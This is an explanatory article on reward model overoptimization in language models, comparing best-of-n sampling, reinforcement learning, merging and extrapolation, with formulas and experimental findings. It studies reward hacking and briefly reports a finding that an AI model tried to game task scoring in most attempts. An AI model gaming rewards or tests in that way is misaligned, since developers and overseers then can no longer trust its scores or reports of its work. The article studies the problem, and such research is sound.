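# Reward model overoptimization without training: best-of-n sampling, merging, extrapolation and decoding settings

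## Optimizing against a reward model without training

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how much a person would like the answer. AI developers use it in place of human judgment, which is too slow and expensive to collect millions of times. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that its answers score higher. Because the score is only an estimate, optimizing it too far makes the answers worse even as the score keeps rising. Researchers call this reward model overoptimization, or reward hacking.

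A developer can also use the score without training anything against it. For example, they can sample sixteen answers to a question and show the user the highest-scoring one, or average the weights of two trained models in proportions chosen by the score. Researchers have documented overoptimization thoroughly in reinforcement learning, but the evidence for these other uses is less complete. The extent of overoptimization in them depends heavily on how many separate choices the developer makes using the score.

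### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Reward models learn from comparisons. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), a team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking gives one comparison for every pair of answers, so nine answers yield 36 comparisons.

The usual way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out step by step. The developer takes a language model and adds a small layer that outputs a single number, r. The network scores both answers in a pair, and the difference between the scores gives a predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

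P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Training adjusts the network to maximize the predicted probability of the choices people made, by minimizing the average of −log P over the chosen answers. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would change none of them, and the zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary.

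A model fitted this way is a proxy for what people want, partly because people disagree. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on four groups of these labelers predicted a fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. That is close to the rate at which labelers agree with one another, but the models still mispredict roughly three comparisons in ten. The labelers are also contractors rather than the eventual users, and what they approve of in a controlled setting may differ from what users need.

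A reward model also compresses many qualities into one number. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score. Compression preserves features that merely accompany good answers well. For example, raters tend to give longer answers higher marks, so a reward model can learn to reward length.

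The proxy reward is the score a developer optimizes. The gold reward is the measure of quality the developer cares about, even if it is impractical to obtain.

### Overoptimization and KL divergence

Overoptimization is the range in which the proxy reward keeps rising after the gold reward has peaked and begun to fall. If the proxy overstates an improvement but the gold reward is still rising, that is not overoptimization. Overoptimization is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

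Overoptimization differs from overfitting, as Lambert explains. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, measured by the same metric. An overoptimized model earns higher proxy scores even on new prompts, and the problem is that the proxy is a flawed measure. Training the language model on more prompts would therefore not fix it.

Reward hacking in the wider sense is common in current systems. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the scoring in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. Cases like this mostly involve agents exploiting automatic tests rather than a learned reward model.

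To compare weak and strong optimization, researchers need a measure of how far a model has moved. They generally use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, meaning the language model before any optimization against the reward model. If P(y) is the probability that the optimized model gives answer y, and Q(y) the probability under the reference model, then

KL = Σ P(y) · ln(P(y) / Q(y))

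with the sum running over all possible answers. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. Take a prompt with just two possible answers, which the reference model gives equally often. If the optimized model gives the first answer 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 · ln 1.8 + 0.1 · ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. Identical behavior gives zero. Real models have far too many possible answers to sum over, so in practice a researcher samples answers from the optimized model and averages the difference in log-probability under the two models.

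The measure concerns a model's outputs, regardless of what changed them, so it applies equally to a procedure that only filters answers and leaves the weights unchanged.

### How reinforcement learning uses the score

In RLHF, the reference model is usually a language model that developers have already trained to imitate good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The algorithm draws a prompt, has the model write an answer, and gets a score from the reward model. It then computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would make high-scoring answers more likely, and adjusts the weights slightly in that direction. InstructGPT was trained with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each step. Training takes thousands of these steps, each using new answers and new scores.

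To stop the model from drifting too far, developers commonly subtract a penalty, so that the algorithm maximizes the average of

proxy reward − β · KL

where β sets the price of moving away from the reference model. This problem has an exact ideal solution, known as exponential tilting: multiply the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(λ · r), with λ = 1/β, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. At λ = 1, an extra point of score multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by about 2.7. Nobody can sample from the tilted distribution directly, as Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain, because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible continuation of the text. Reinforcement learning approximates it by changing weights. Sampling methods can approximate it too, with no change to the weights.

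### Settings chosen after training

A post-hoc setting is a number that a developer fixes once training is over. Five kinds matter here.

| Setting | What it changes | Numbers to tune | When the reward model scores answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Which of n sampled answers the user receives | One: n | For every prompt, n times |
| Soft best-of-n | The same, through a random draw that favors high scores | Two: n and λ | For every prompt, n times |
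| Merge coefficients | The weights, as an average of several trained models | One for two models; many more if each layer has its own | Only during the search for a setting |
| Extrapolation strength | The weights, moved past a trained model | One: α | Only during the search for a setting |
| Decoding parameters | The probabilities from which the model draws each next token | Usually one to three | Only during the search for a setting |

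Best-of-n is the simplest method. The reference model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, often rely on related techniques. Soft best-of-n instead samples one of the n answers with probability proportional to exp(λ · r), where r is the answer's score. The choice is almost uniform when λ is near zero and approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ becomes very large.

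Merging combines the weights of existing models. In the basic version, the new weights are λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two models and λ (unrelated to the λ of soft best-of-n) is the merge coefficient. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) describes this version, then extends it by giving each layer its own mixing values. Akiba and colleagues searched for good values with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that tries a batch of candidates and shifts the next batch toward the better ones. They scored candidates on task measures such as accuracy on math problems. If a reward model's score replaced accuracy, the same search would optimize against a proxy.

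Extrapolation moves a model's weights further in the direction that training moved them. In *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) take a model's weights before preference training, θ₀, and after it, θ₁, and compute θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀). An extrapolation strength of α = 0.3 moves the weights 30% further along the same line. The researchers tried five values of α, from 0.1 to 0.5, and kept the one with the highest average reward score on a development set of prompts.

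Decoding parameters control how a model turns its probabilities into text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Temperature flattens or sharpens the distribution over next tokens. Top-k restricts sampling to the k most likely tokens, and top-p restricts it to the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches p. Developers often set these parameters by habit, for instance using a temperature between 0.7 and 1.0, but they can also try several values and keep whichever scores best.

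Researchers have used reward scores to choose between options since RLHF was first applied to chat models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text to put before the user's prompt, so that plain GPT-3 could be compared fairly with InstructGPT. The team chose the prefix with the highest reward score on validation prompts. They also chose among fine-tuned models by reward score. That second use looks sound, because training past one pass over the data raised both the reward score and human ratings, even though it made the models worse at predicting held-out text.

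### Scoring every answer or scoring once

Suppose two answers to a question are equally good, but the reward model happens to overrate one of them by a point. Best-of-n returns the overrated one. The candidates and the scoring errors change with each prompt, and a larger n makes it more likely that the reward model greatly overrates at least one candidate. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the item's value.

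A search over extrapolation strengths uses reward model scores to make far fewer choices than best-of-n does. With 1,000 development prompts and five values of α, the reward model produces 5,000 scores, which are averaged for each α to make a single choice among the five. Accidental errors raise the scores of individual answers as often as they lower them, so they mostly cancel in an average over 1,000 prompts. Best-of-16 on the same prompts would use 16,000 scores to make 1,000 separate choices, each affected by the errors on its own sixteen answers. Once α is fixed, the reward model does not score the answers that users get, so it cannot select the ones it overrates.

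Averaging over prompts does not remove errors that have the same sign on most of them. If the reward model favors longer answers and a larger α makes answers longer, the extra length raises the average score even if the answers are no better, and the chosen α then affects every user. This follows from how averages behave, but measuring how large the remaining error is in practice requires experiments.

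The protection also weakens as the search grows. Evolutionary searches over merges may need hundreds of candidate evaluations, according to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), and each extra candidate is another chance for one to get a high average score by luck. *Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) evolves a small network that computes new merge coefficients for each prompt and each layer. For a language model whose internal state at each layer has 4,096 numbers, this network would have over a million parameters, so calling it a "setting" is a stretch. The reward functions are used only during the search, but the search could in principle discover which kinds of prompt their errors reward. Kong and colleagues score each generation on a new batch of prompts, which weeds out candidates that were merely lucky on one batch but not those that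 benefit from a bias common to all batches.

Merging and extrapolation use no gradients when tuning their coefficients, but both depend on earlier training. Kong and colleagues merge expert models that PPO had already trained, each toward its own objective. Extrapolation follows a direction that comes from preference training. The models that Zheng and colleagues extrapolated had gone through either RLHF or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Such a model may already have reward hacking in its weights before anyone tunes a coefficient. Zheng and colleagues reduced one risk by choosing α with a reward model that had not been used to train any of their models.

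### The standard experiment

To detect overoptimization a researcher has to know the gold reward, and human ratings are a poor fit for the job. The effects are small and a curve has many points, so the number of labels required is very large. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around this by letting a large reward model play the part of the human judges. Their procedure has become the usual template:

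1. Declare the score of a large reward model to be the gold reward. Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT.
2. Have the reference model write pairs of answers, and mark the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 such comparisons and held back a tenth for validation.
3. Train a smaller reward model on those labels. This is the proxy, and theirs ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
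4. Optimize against the proxy with gradually increasing strength, and record both scores along the way.

Because the zero of a reward scale is arbitrary, they shifted each reward model's scores so that the reference model's answers scored zero on average. They then plotted both scores against the KL divergence from the reference model. The gold score rose and then fell, both for reinforcement learning and for best-of-n. When the horizontal axis shows a post-hoc setting instead, the peak setting is the value where the gold score is highest, which is the best value a developer could have chosen.

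Using a gold model in place of human labelers makes such experiments affordable but less realistic. The gold model always gives the same pair the same label, whereas human labelers disagree on about a quarter of pairs. Gao and colleagues caution that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. Mistakes shared by the gold and proxy models count as quality, so the experiment probably understates the harm a human judge would see. It also leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they intend.

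Gao and colleagues used this design for reinforcement learning and best-of-n, and left other ways of applying optimization pressure to future work. A researcher could use it for other methods by putting a merge coefficient or a temperature on the horizontal axis.

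## Best-of-n and reinforcement learning: the measured curves

The 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues are still the main direct comparison between training against a reward model and using it only to select outputs. Both methods overoptimized, but the point at which best-of-n does so depends heavily on the quality of the reward model. The best n can range from a dozen to more than a thousand.

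### How selection changes the output distribution

Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring of n independent answers from the reference model, so it returns any given answer with at most n times its original probability. If one reference answer in 10,000 has a particular fault, best-of-16 returns an answer with that fault at most 16 times in 10,000, however highly the reward model scores it. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and can train a model to start every answer with a phrase the reference model almost never wrote.

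The KL divergence of best-of-n has a simple formula. Suppose that no two answers get the same score and that the model almost never writes the same answer twice. Describe each answer by u, the share of the reference model's answers that score lower. Under the reference model, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws lies below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so under best-of-n the density of u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

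KL = ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because ln u averages −1/n under best-of-n. The result depends only on n, not on the language model or the reward model. The divergence is 1.8 nats for best-of-16, 5.9 for best-of-1,000, and 10.0 for best-of-60,000. At large n each doubling adds only about 0.69 nats, so a divergence of 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion answers per prompt.

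This formula is in general only an upper bound on the divergence, as *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved, although many papers have treated it as exact. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n samples are the worse one, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, that probability approaches zero and the divergence levels off at ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula already gives 1.8 nats at n = 16 and keeps growing. It overestimates the divergence here because the samples repeat, and a repeated answer gives best-of-n nothing new to choose from.

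The error is negligible for long answers. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. A hundred-token answer whose tokens each had an 80% chance would have a probability of about one in five billion. If no answer is more likely than that, the error at n = 1,000 is below a thousandth of a nat. But on a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose even at n of about 20. Because the formula overstates the divergence, curves drawn with it understate what best-of-n achieves per nat.

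The same paper shows that when the reward model is the judge, best-of-n beats a single reference answer at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 94% for n = 16 and 99% for n = 100. Beyond n = 100, further sampling mostly selects among answers that the reward model already ranks in about the top 1%. This helps only if the reward model can distinguish between those answers.

### One pool of samples for the whole curve

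To measure a curve over n without drawing a new batch of answers for each value of n, Gao and colleagues used an estimator from WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser. They drew one large pool of N answers per prompt, scored them with both reward models, and sorted them by proxy reward from lowest to highest.

Now imagine picking n answers at random from the pool. The answer at rank i wins exactly when it is among the n and the other n − 1 all come from the i − 1 answers below it. The probability of this is

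C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the gold scores with these probabilities as weights gives the expected gold reward of best-of-n. In a pool of four answers with n = 2, the weights from lowest to highest rank are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. With n = 4 the top answer gets all the weight. Every n up to N comes from the same samples.

The estimator is unbiased, but its estimates are least certain at the right-hand end of the curve. As n approaches N, the estimate for each prompt rests on very few answers, and at n = N on just one. Any decline in gold reward shows up at that end, so researchers need many prompts to measure it, which takes a lot of compute. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports about 700 hours on A100 processors to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of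 1,000 prompts.

### The curves from 2022

For their main experiment, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on human demonstrations and used it as the reference model. They dropped two proxy reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters, which barely beat chance. For reinforcement learning, they used PPO with no KL penalty. They rescaled the gold scores to a variance of one, so a gain of 1 is one standard deviation of the gold score.

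Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fit the gold reward:

- Best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n, α is the initial gain per unit of d, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks as d grows. The square root is a natural scale because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance.

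Both formulas were found by trial and error, not derived from theory. The one for reinforcement learning cannot be right close to the reference model, because its slope there is infinite. Variants without this defect, such as replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), extrapolated worse. Neither formula fits the proxy reward satisfactorily. The proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to d, but it curves enough that a straight line predicts it badly.

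The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and the formula then correctly predicted new results up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. For reinforcement learning, they checked only that a curve fitted to the early part of a run also fit the rest well. This is weaker evidence because they had already seen full runs when they chose the formula.

Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold reward is highest at

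d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β ln d − β, which gives

d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward equals βd

The gold score peaks at α/(2β), although one caption in the paper labels this value as the maximum gold score itself. Past the peak, the best-of-n curve returns to the reference model's level at four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve returns to that level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its own peak, so by this measure it declines more slowly.

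If α = 1 and β = 0.2, which are illustrative values and not fitted ones, the peak is at d = 2.5. That is a divergence of 6.25 nats, which best-of-n reaches at an n of about 1,400.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward | Share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 54% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.99 | 79% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 | 94% |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 | 100% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | 93% |

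Sixteen samples already give most of the benefit. Going far past the peak reduces quality only slightly, though it wastes an enormous amount of computation. But with a worse reward model, where β is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the peak moves to 1.56 nats, or an n of about 12, and at n = 1,400 the entire gain is gone. The peak n is so sensitive to β because n grows exponentially with the divergence. A developer who copies a value of n from a system with a different reward model could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

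These curves are averages over many prompts, and the scores for a single prompt are much more erratic. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a 12-million-parameter proxy. At n = 10 the system answered "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it returned a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it gave an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model in these experiments is also a neural network, and it scored the pothole answer above the correct one.

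### Comparing the methods

At equal KL divergence, reinforcement learning has improved the gold reward less than best-of-n, and has also damaged it less. Gao and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as using KL far less efficiently. Their intuition is that best-of-n searches close to the reference model, with a divergence that grows like ln n, whereas each training step starts where the last one ended. Without a KL penalty, the divergence in their reinforcement learning runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

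KL divergence measures how far a model's outputs have moved, not how hard the procedure has optimized. A model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, such as preferring one synonym to another, which adds divergence without affecting either score. A small, well-aimed change can affect the scores while adding little divergence. The later downturn in reinforcement learning's curve therefore doesn't show that it is the safer method. The researchers concluded that KL divergence works well for comparing runs of one method but should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

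Theory suggests that the extra divergence comes from the training process rather than the objective. The ideal solution to KL-regularized reinforcement learning is exponential tilting, and in Beirami and colleagues' small examples, best-of-n achieved nearly the best possible win rate for its divergence. A perfect reinforcement learning algorithm should therefore look much like best-of-n on this plot, but PPO falls short of that ideal.

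Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, provide two further pieces of evidence. They proved that under exponential tilting with a small divergence, the gain in quality is approximately

A · √KL + B · KL

When B is negative, this is exactly the best-of-n formula from 2022, with α = A and β = −B. The coefficient A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and gold reward, times the standard deviation of the gold reward. They estimated A and B from human ratings of some items, including summaries and translations, and the two coefficients together predicted the gains on other items better than A alone did. This gives the start of the curve a theoretical basis and some support from human judgments. It does not establish the later fall, because they tested only up to 0.1 nats, and even best-of-2 reaches 0.19.

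They also found that a model trained with DPO had about half the gain that exponential tilting would give at the same divergence, as judged by a separate reward model. This agrees with the inefficiency measured in 2022, although DPO is a different algorithm and the trained model was much closer to the reference model.

Gao and colleagues found that the curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, a reasonable comparison because both methods directly increase proxy reward. Reinforcement learning at first needs a larger increase in proxy reward to match the gold reward of best-of-n, but it reaches a higher peak. In that experiment, best-of-n was the better way to get a moderate improvement, while reinforcement learning could produce a larger one if the developer stopped training near the peak.

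Each of the other post-hoc methods also needs its own measured curve. A researcher can sample from a merged or extrapolated model and estimate its KL divergence from the reference model, but that estimate doesn't justify reading the expected gold reward off the best-of-n curve. If PPO and best-of-n differ this much at equal divergence, there is no reason to expect averaged weights to match either.

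In the 2022 reinforcement learning experiments, a KL penalty acted like early stopping. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, and a stronger penalty made the run settle at a lower divergence. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, so it widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training setup.

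With a single reward model trained on noisy labels, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, which significantly reduced the final gold reward. Stopping training too early would be expected to have the same effect. To set the penalty or decide when to stop, the developer has to know where the gold reward peaks, just as when choosing n.

### The size of the proxy and of the language model

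Larger proxies allow more optimization. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that α and β both change smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, and only β changed. In both cases β falls as the proxy grows. With α fixed, a lower β gives reinforcement learning a later and higher peak, and the effect is strong because β appears in an exponent. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to about 20. These numbers are again only illustrative, but they show why a modest improvement in the reward model can change how long a developer should train.

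The size of the language model had surprisingly little effect on overoptimization. The team compared the 1.2-billion-parameter model with a 6-billion-parameter one, using the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger model started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, as expected of a model that already gives better answers. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also similar. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. Two sizes are not enough to establish a trend, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

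### A perfect ranking can be a poor training signal

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning also depend on different properties of the reward model. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score, or compressing them into a narrow range without changing their order, doesn't change which answer is selected. If the reward model always ranks answers correctly, best-of-n always returns the best answer in the sample, and a larger n never hurts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal result that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

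The same reward model can be nearly useless for reinforcement learning. Policy gradient algorithms such as PPO make an answer more likely to the extent that it scores better than the model's other answers. If all the answers the model is likely to write have almost the same score, the algorithm changes the model very slowly, even when the reward model ranks those answers perfectly. Razin and colleagues proved that as the variance of the reward over the model's own answers shrinks, the training time needed to achieve a given improvement grows at least as fast as that variance to the power −1/3. They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives a very high score to one good answer.

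To test this, the researchers used a public reward model called ArmoRM as the gold reward and trained five proxies on different mixtures of data. They made a sixth by compressing the differences between the gold reward's scores while keeping the order of the answers. With all the reward models on a common scale, the compressed one had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11. The trained proxy with the highest variance, 0.63, correctly ranked just 66% of the pairs of answers from the language model itself. The researchers then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model against each reward model for six passes through the prompts.

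The perfectly accurate reward model raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes, one of the proxies did better than training on the gold reward directly. After one pass, the improvement in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with a reward model's variance and −0.28 with its accuracy on the language model's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy correlated best, at 0.94. These figures may not generalize, because they come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was artificially constructed.

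A reward model's accuracy still matters once training runs long enough. Razin and colleagues note that the gold reward levels off sooner when a model is trained on a proxy than when it is trained on the gold reward itself, and may then fall. High reward variance makes the proxy reward rise quickly, but accuracy determines whether the gold reward rises with it. In their second experiment, a publicly available reward model had the highest variance for every language model they tried. It produced the largest increases in proxy reward, but the gold reward did not rise accordingly because the reward model was inaccurate.

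*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern. It tested over 100 reward models on picking the one correct answer out of four, and then used reward models for both best-of-n and PPO. Benchmark scores correlated strongly with best-of-n results. High scores were helpful but not sufficient for PPO, where performance could drop significantly if the reward model came from a different lineage of models than the language model being trained. Ranking accuracy is therefore a more reliable guide when choosing a reward model for best-of-n than for training.

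Some other post-hoc settings lack this advantage. A search over merge coefficients or extrapolation strengths usually compares average scores, which depend on the size of the differences between scores as well as their order. Compressing the top of the reward scale could therefore change which coefficient or strength has the highest average without changing the ranking of any two answers. Soft best-of-n also depends on the differences, because its weights are exponentials of the scores. With a fixed λ and heavily compressed scores, it would choose almost at random.

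### Later experiments

Coste and colleagues repeated the comparison with open models. Their language model had 1.4 billion parameters, their proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and their gold model 7 billion. They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500 (8.4 nats) and PPO for 3,000 steps. The results broadly matched those from 2022, including the benefits of larger proxies and more data.

Overoptimization from best-of-n did not show clearly in their setup, however, until they flipped a quarter of the preference labels at random. Noisy labels may well be closer to practice than clean ones, since human labelers often disagree, but people disagree mostly about close calls, and random flips also corrupt the easy comparisons. Five proxies that differed only in their random seed also behaved differently under best-of-n. The one with the worst validation loss did not overoptimize at all, while others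 with better losses did.

The PPO curves in that paper extend to 150 nats, which makes reinforcement learning look even more inefficient in its use of KL than it is. For PPO, the researchers estimated the divergence as half the average squared log-probability ratio, because the usual estimate is noisy and can be negative. Their estimate is accurate only for small changes. If it is applied to whole answers, as their formula is written, an estimate of 150 nats means the true divergence is at most √300, or about 17 nats. The best-of-n points use the standard formula. PPO still moved further from the initial policy than best-of-n did, but by a much smaller factor than the axes suggest.

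Best-of-n and PPO also fail differently. At the end of optimization against a single reward model, best-of-n answers were short and sometimes wrong or invented, while PPO answers were very long and repetitive. When asked for the airport nearest Seattle, the PPO model wrote repeatedly that the airport was a major hub. The answers differ because best-of-n can raise any answer's probability only by a limited amount. A reference model rarely rambles like that, so best-of-n has few such answers to pick from, whereas training can make rambling the norm.

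Other groups have since reproduced the rise and fall, but only for trained models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) shows it for PPO with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran the most extensive recent study, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their reward models are language models that read two stories and name the better one, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. They used these judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to train story-writing models with 0.6 to 8 billion, through a form of DPO that keeps collecting new pairs from the model being trained. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes supplied the gold reward, expressed as chess-style Elo ratings.

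Their results support the view that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how well it works in training. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, models trained with judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak gold rating. Models trained with the reasoning judges also overoptimized more, losing an average of 130 Elo points from the peak to the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not have caused these differences. A small check with another judge was inconclusive about which kind produces better stories.

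Raychev and colleagues' finding on language model size differs from the 2022 result. Under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter model peaked around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter model around step 320, and the two smaller models near the end of the run, at roughly step 460. Larger models may find a judge's weaknesses sooner. But this comparison counts training steps, while the earlier one used KL divergence, so both findings could be true if larger models moved further from their starting point with each step. In the 2022 experiments, however, the 6-billion-parameter model had moved less than the smaller one after the same number of steps. Under the judges that answered immediately, larger models kept reaching higher gold ratings.

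They also found a case where constraining the model did harm. In DPO, a coefficient β plays the same role as the KL penalty. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from about 360 to 1,122, which suggests that the judge could have supported much more improvement than the more constrained runs achieved. Even so, stories with a high gold rating could have a serious defect. In one setting, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. Best-of-16 could produce that result only if the reference model already began about 6% of its stories that way.

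Of these later training studies, only the one by Coste and colleagues includes best-of-n. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured best-of-n curves up to n = 8,192 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They found the same pattern for simulated exponential tilting, but left actual training to future work. The evidence directly comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning therefore still comes from language models of 1.2 to 6 billion parameters, all trained with PPO.

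## Why choosing the highest score can lower quality

Best-of-n tends to pick answers that the reward model has overrated, so gold reward improves less than proxy reward. Random mistakes alone would only slow the improvement. Gold reward eventually falls only if the reward model's mistakes are worst among the answers with the highest scores.

### Random noise

Suppose each answer has a gold reward X and the reward model gives it a score of X + Z, where Z is an error independent of X. Both are normally distributed with mean zero. A high score can come from a good answer, a positive error, or both. If X and Z have the same variance, each accounts for half the score on average, so an answer that scores 3 has an expected gold reward of 1.5.

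With unequal variances, the expected gold reward is still proportional to the score. The slope is the covariance of X with the score, divided by the variance of the score. Because X and Z are independent, the covariance is Var(X) and the variance of the score is Var(X) + Var(Z). Therefore

expected gold gain = proxy gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Gao and colleagues prove this formula and show that it holds approximately for a non-normal error that stays within a very narrow range. The table applies the formula to best-of-n when X and Z each have variance 1. The last column gives the gain from a reward model with no error.

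| n | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Gold gain without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

At every n, half of the gain in proxy score is a real gain in quality, and the other half is error. The errors average zero over all answers, but choosing the highest score favors answers that the reward model overrates, an effect called the winner's curse. At n = 16, the winning answer's score is too high by 1.25 on average. With noise this large, the developer gains about 29% less quality than with a perfect reward model.

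The same formula applies when the candidates are whole models. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives it for a system that proposes several updates to itself and keeps the one with the highest measured score. The paper also considers a single update that makes the model worse by e, when the measurement noise has a standard deviation of e. A rule that accepts any positive measured gain would accept this harmful update about 16% of the time, and in those cases the measurement would be too high by 1.53e on average.

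Under this model, though, more selection always helps on average, because the gold gain is a fixed fraction of the proxy gain, which keeps growing with n. Gao and colleagues concluded that this kind of noise could not fully explain their curves, in which gold reward eventually fell. They attribute part of the initial shortfall in gold reward to noise, and the later decline mostly to the reward model failing on unusual answers. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. They did not test this interpretation of the curves separately.

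### Heavy-tailed errors

Extreme values of a normal distribution are very rare. Fewer than 1% of values at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that a very high score therefore most likely combines a fairly high gold reward with a fairly large error, because an extreme value of either one alone would be much less likely.

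A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a level x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. If this probability is proportional to 1/x³, for example, doubling x divides it by eight, whether x goes from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. When a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score almost always comes from one huge error, which carries no information about the answer's quality.

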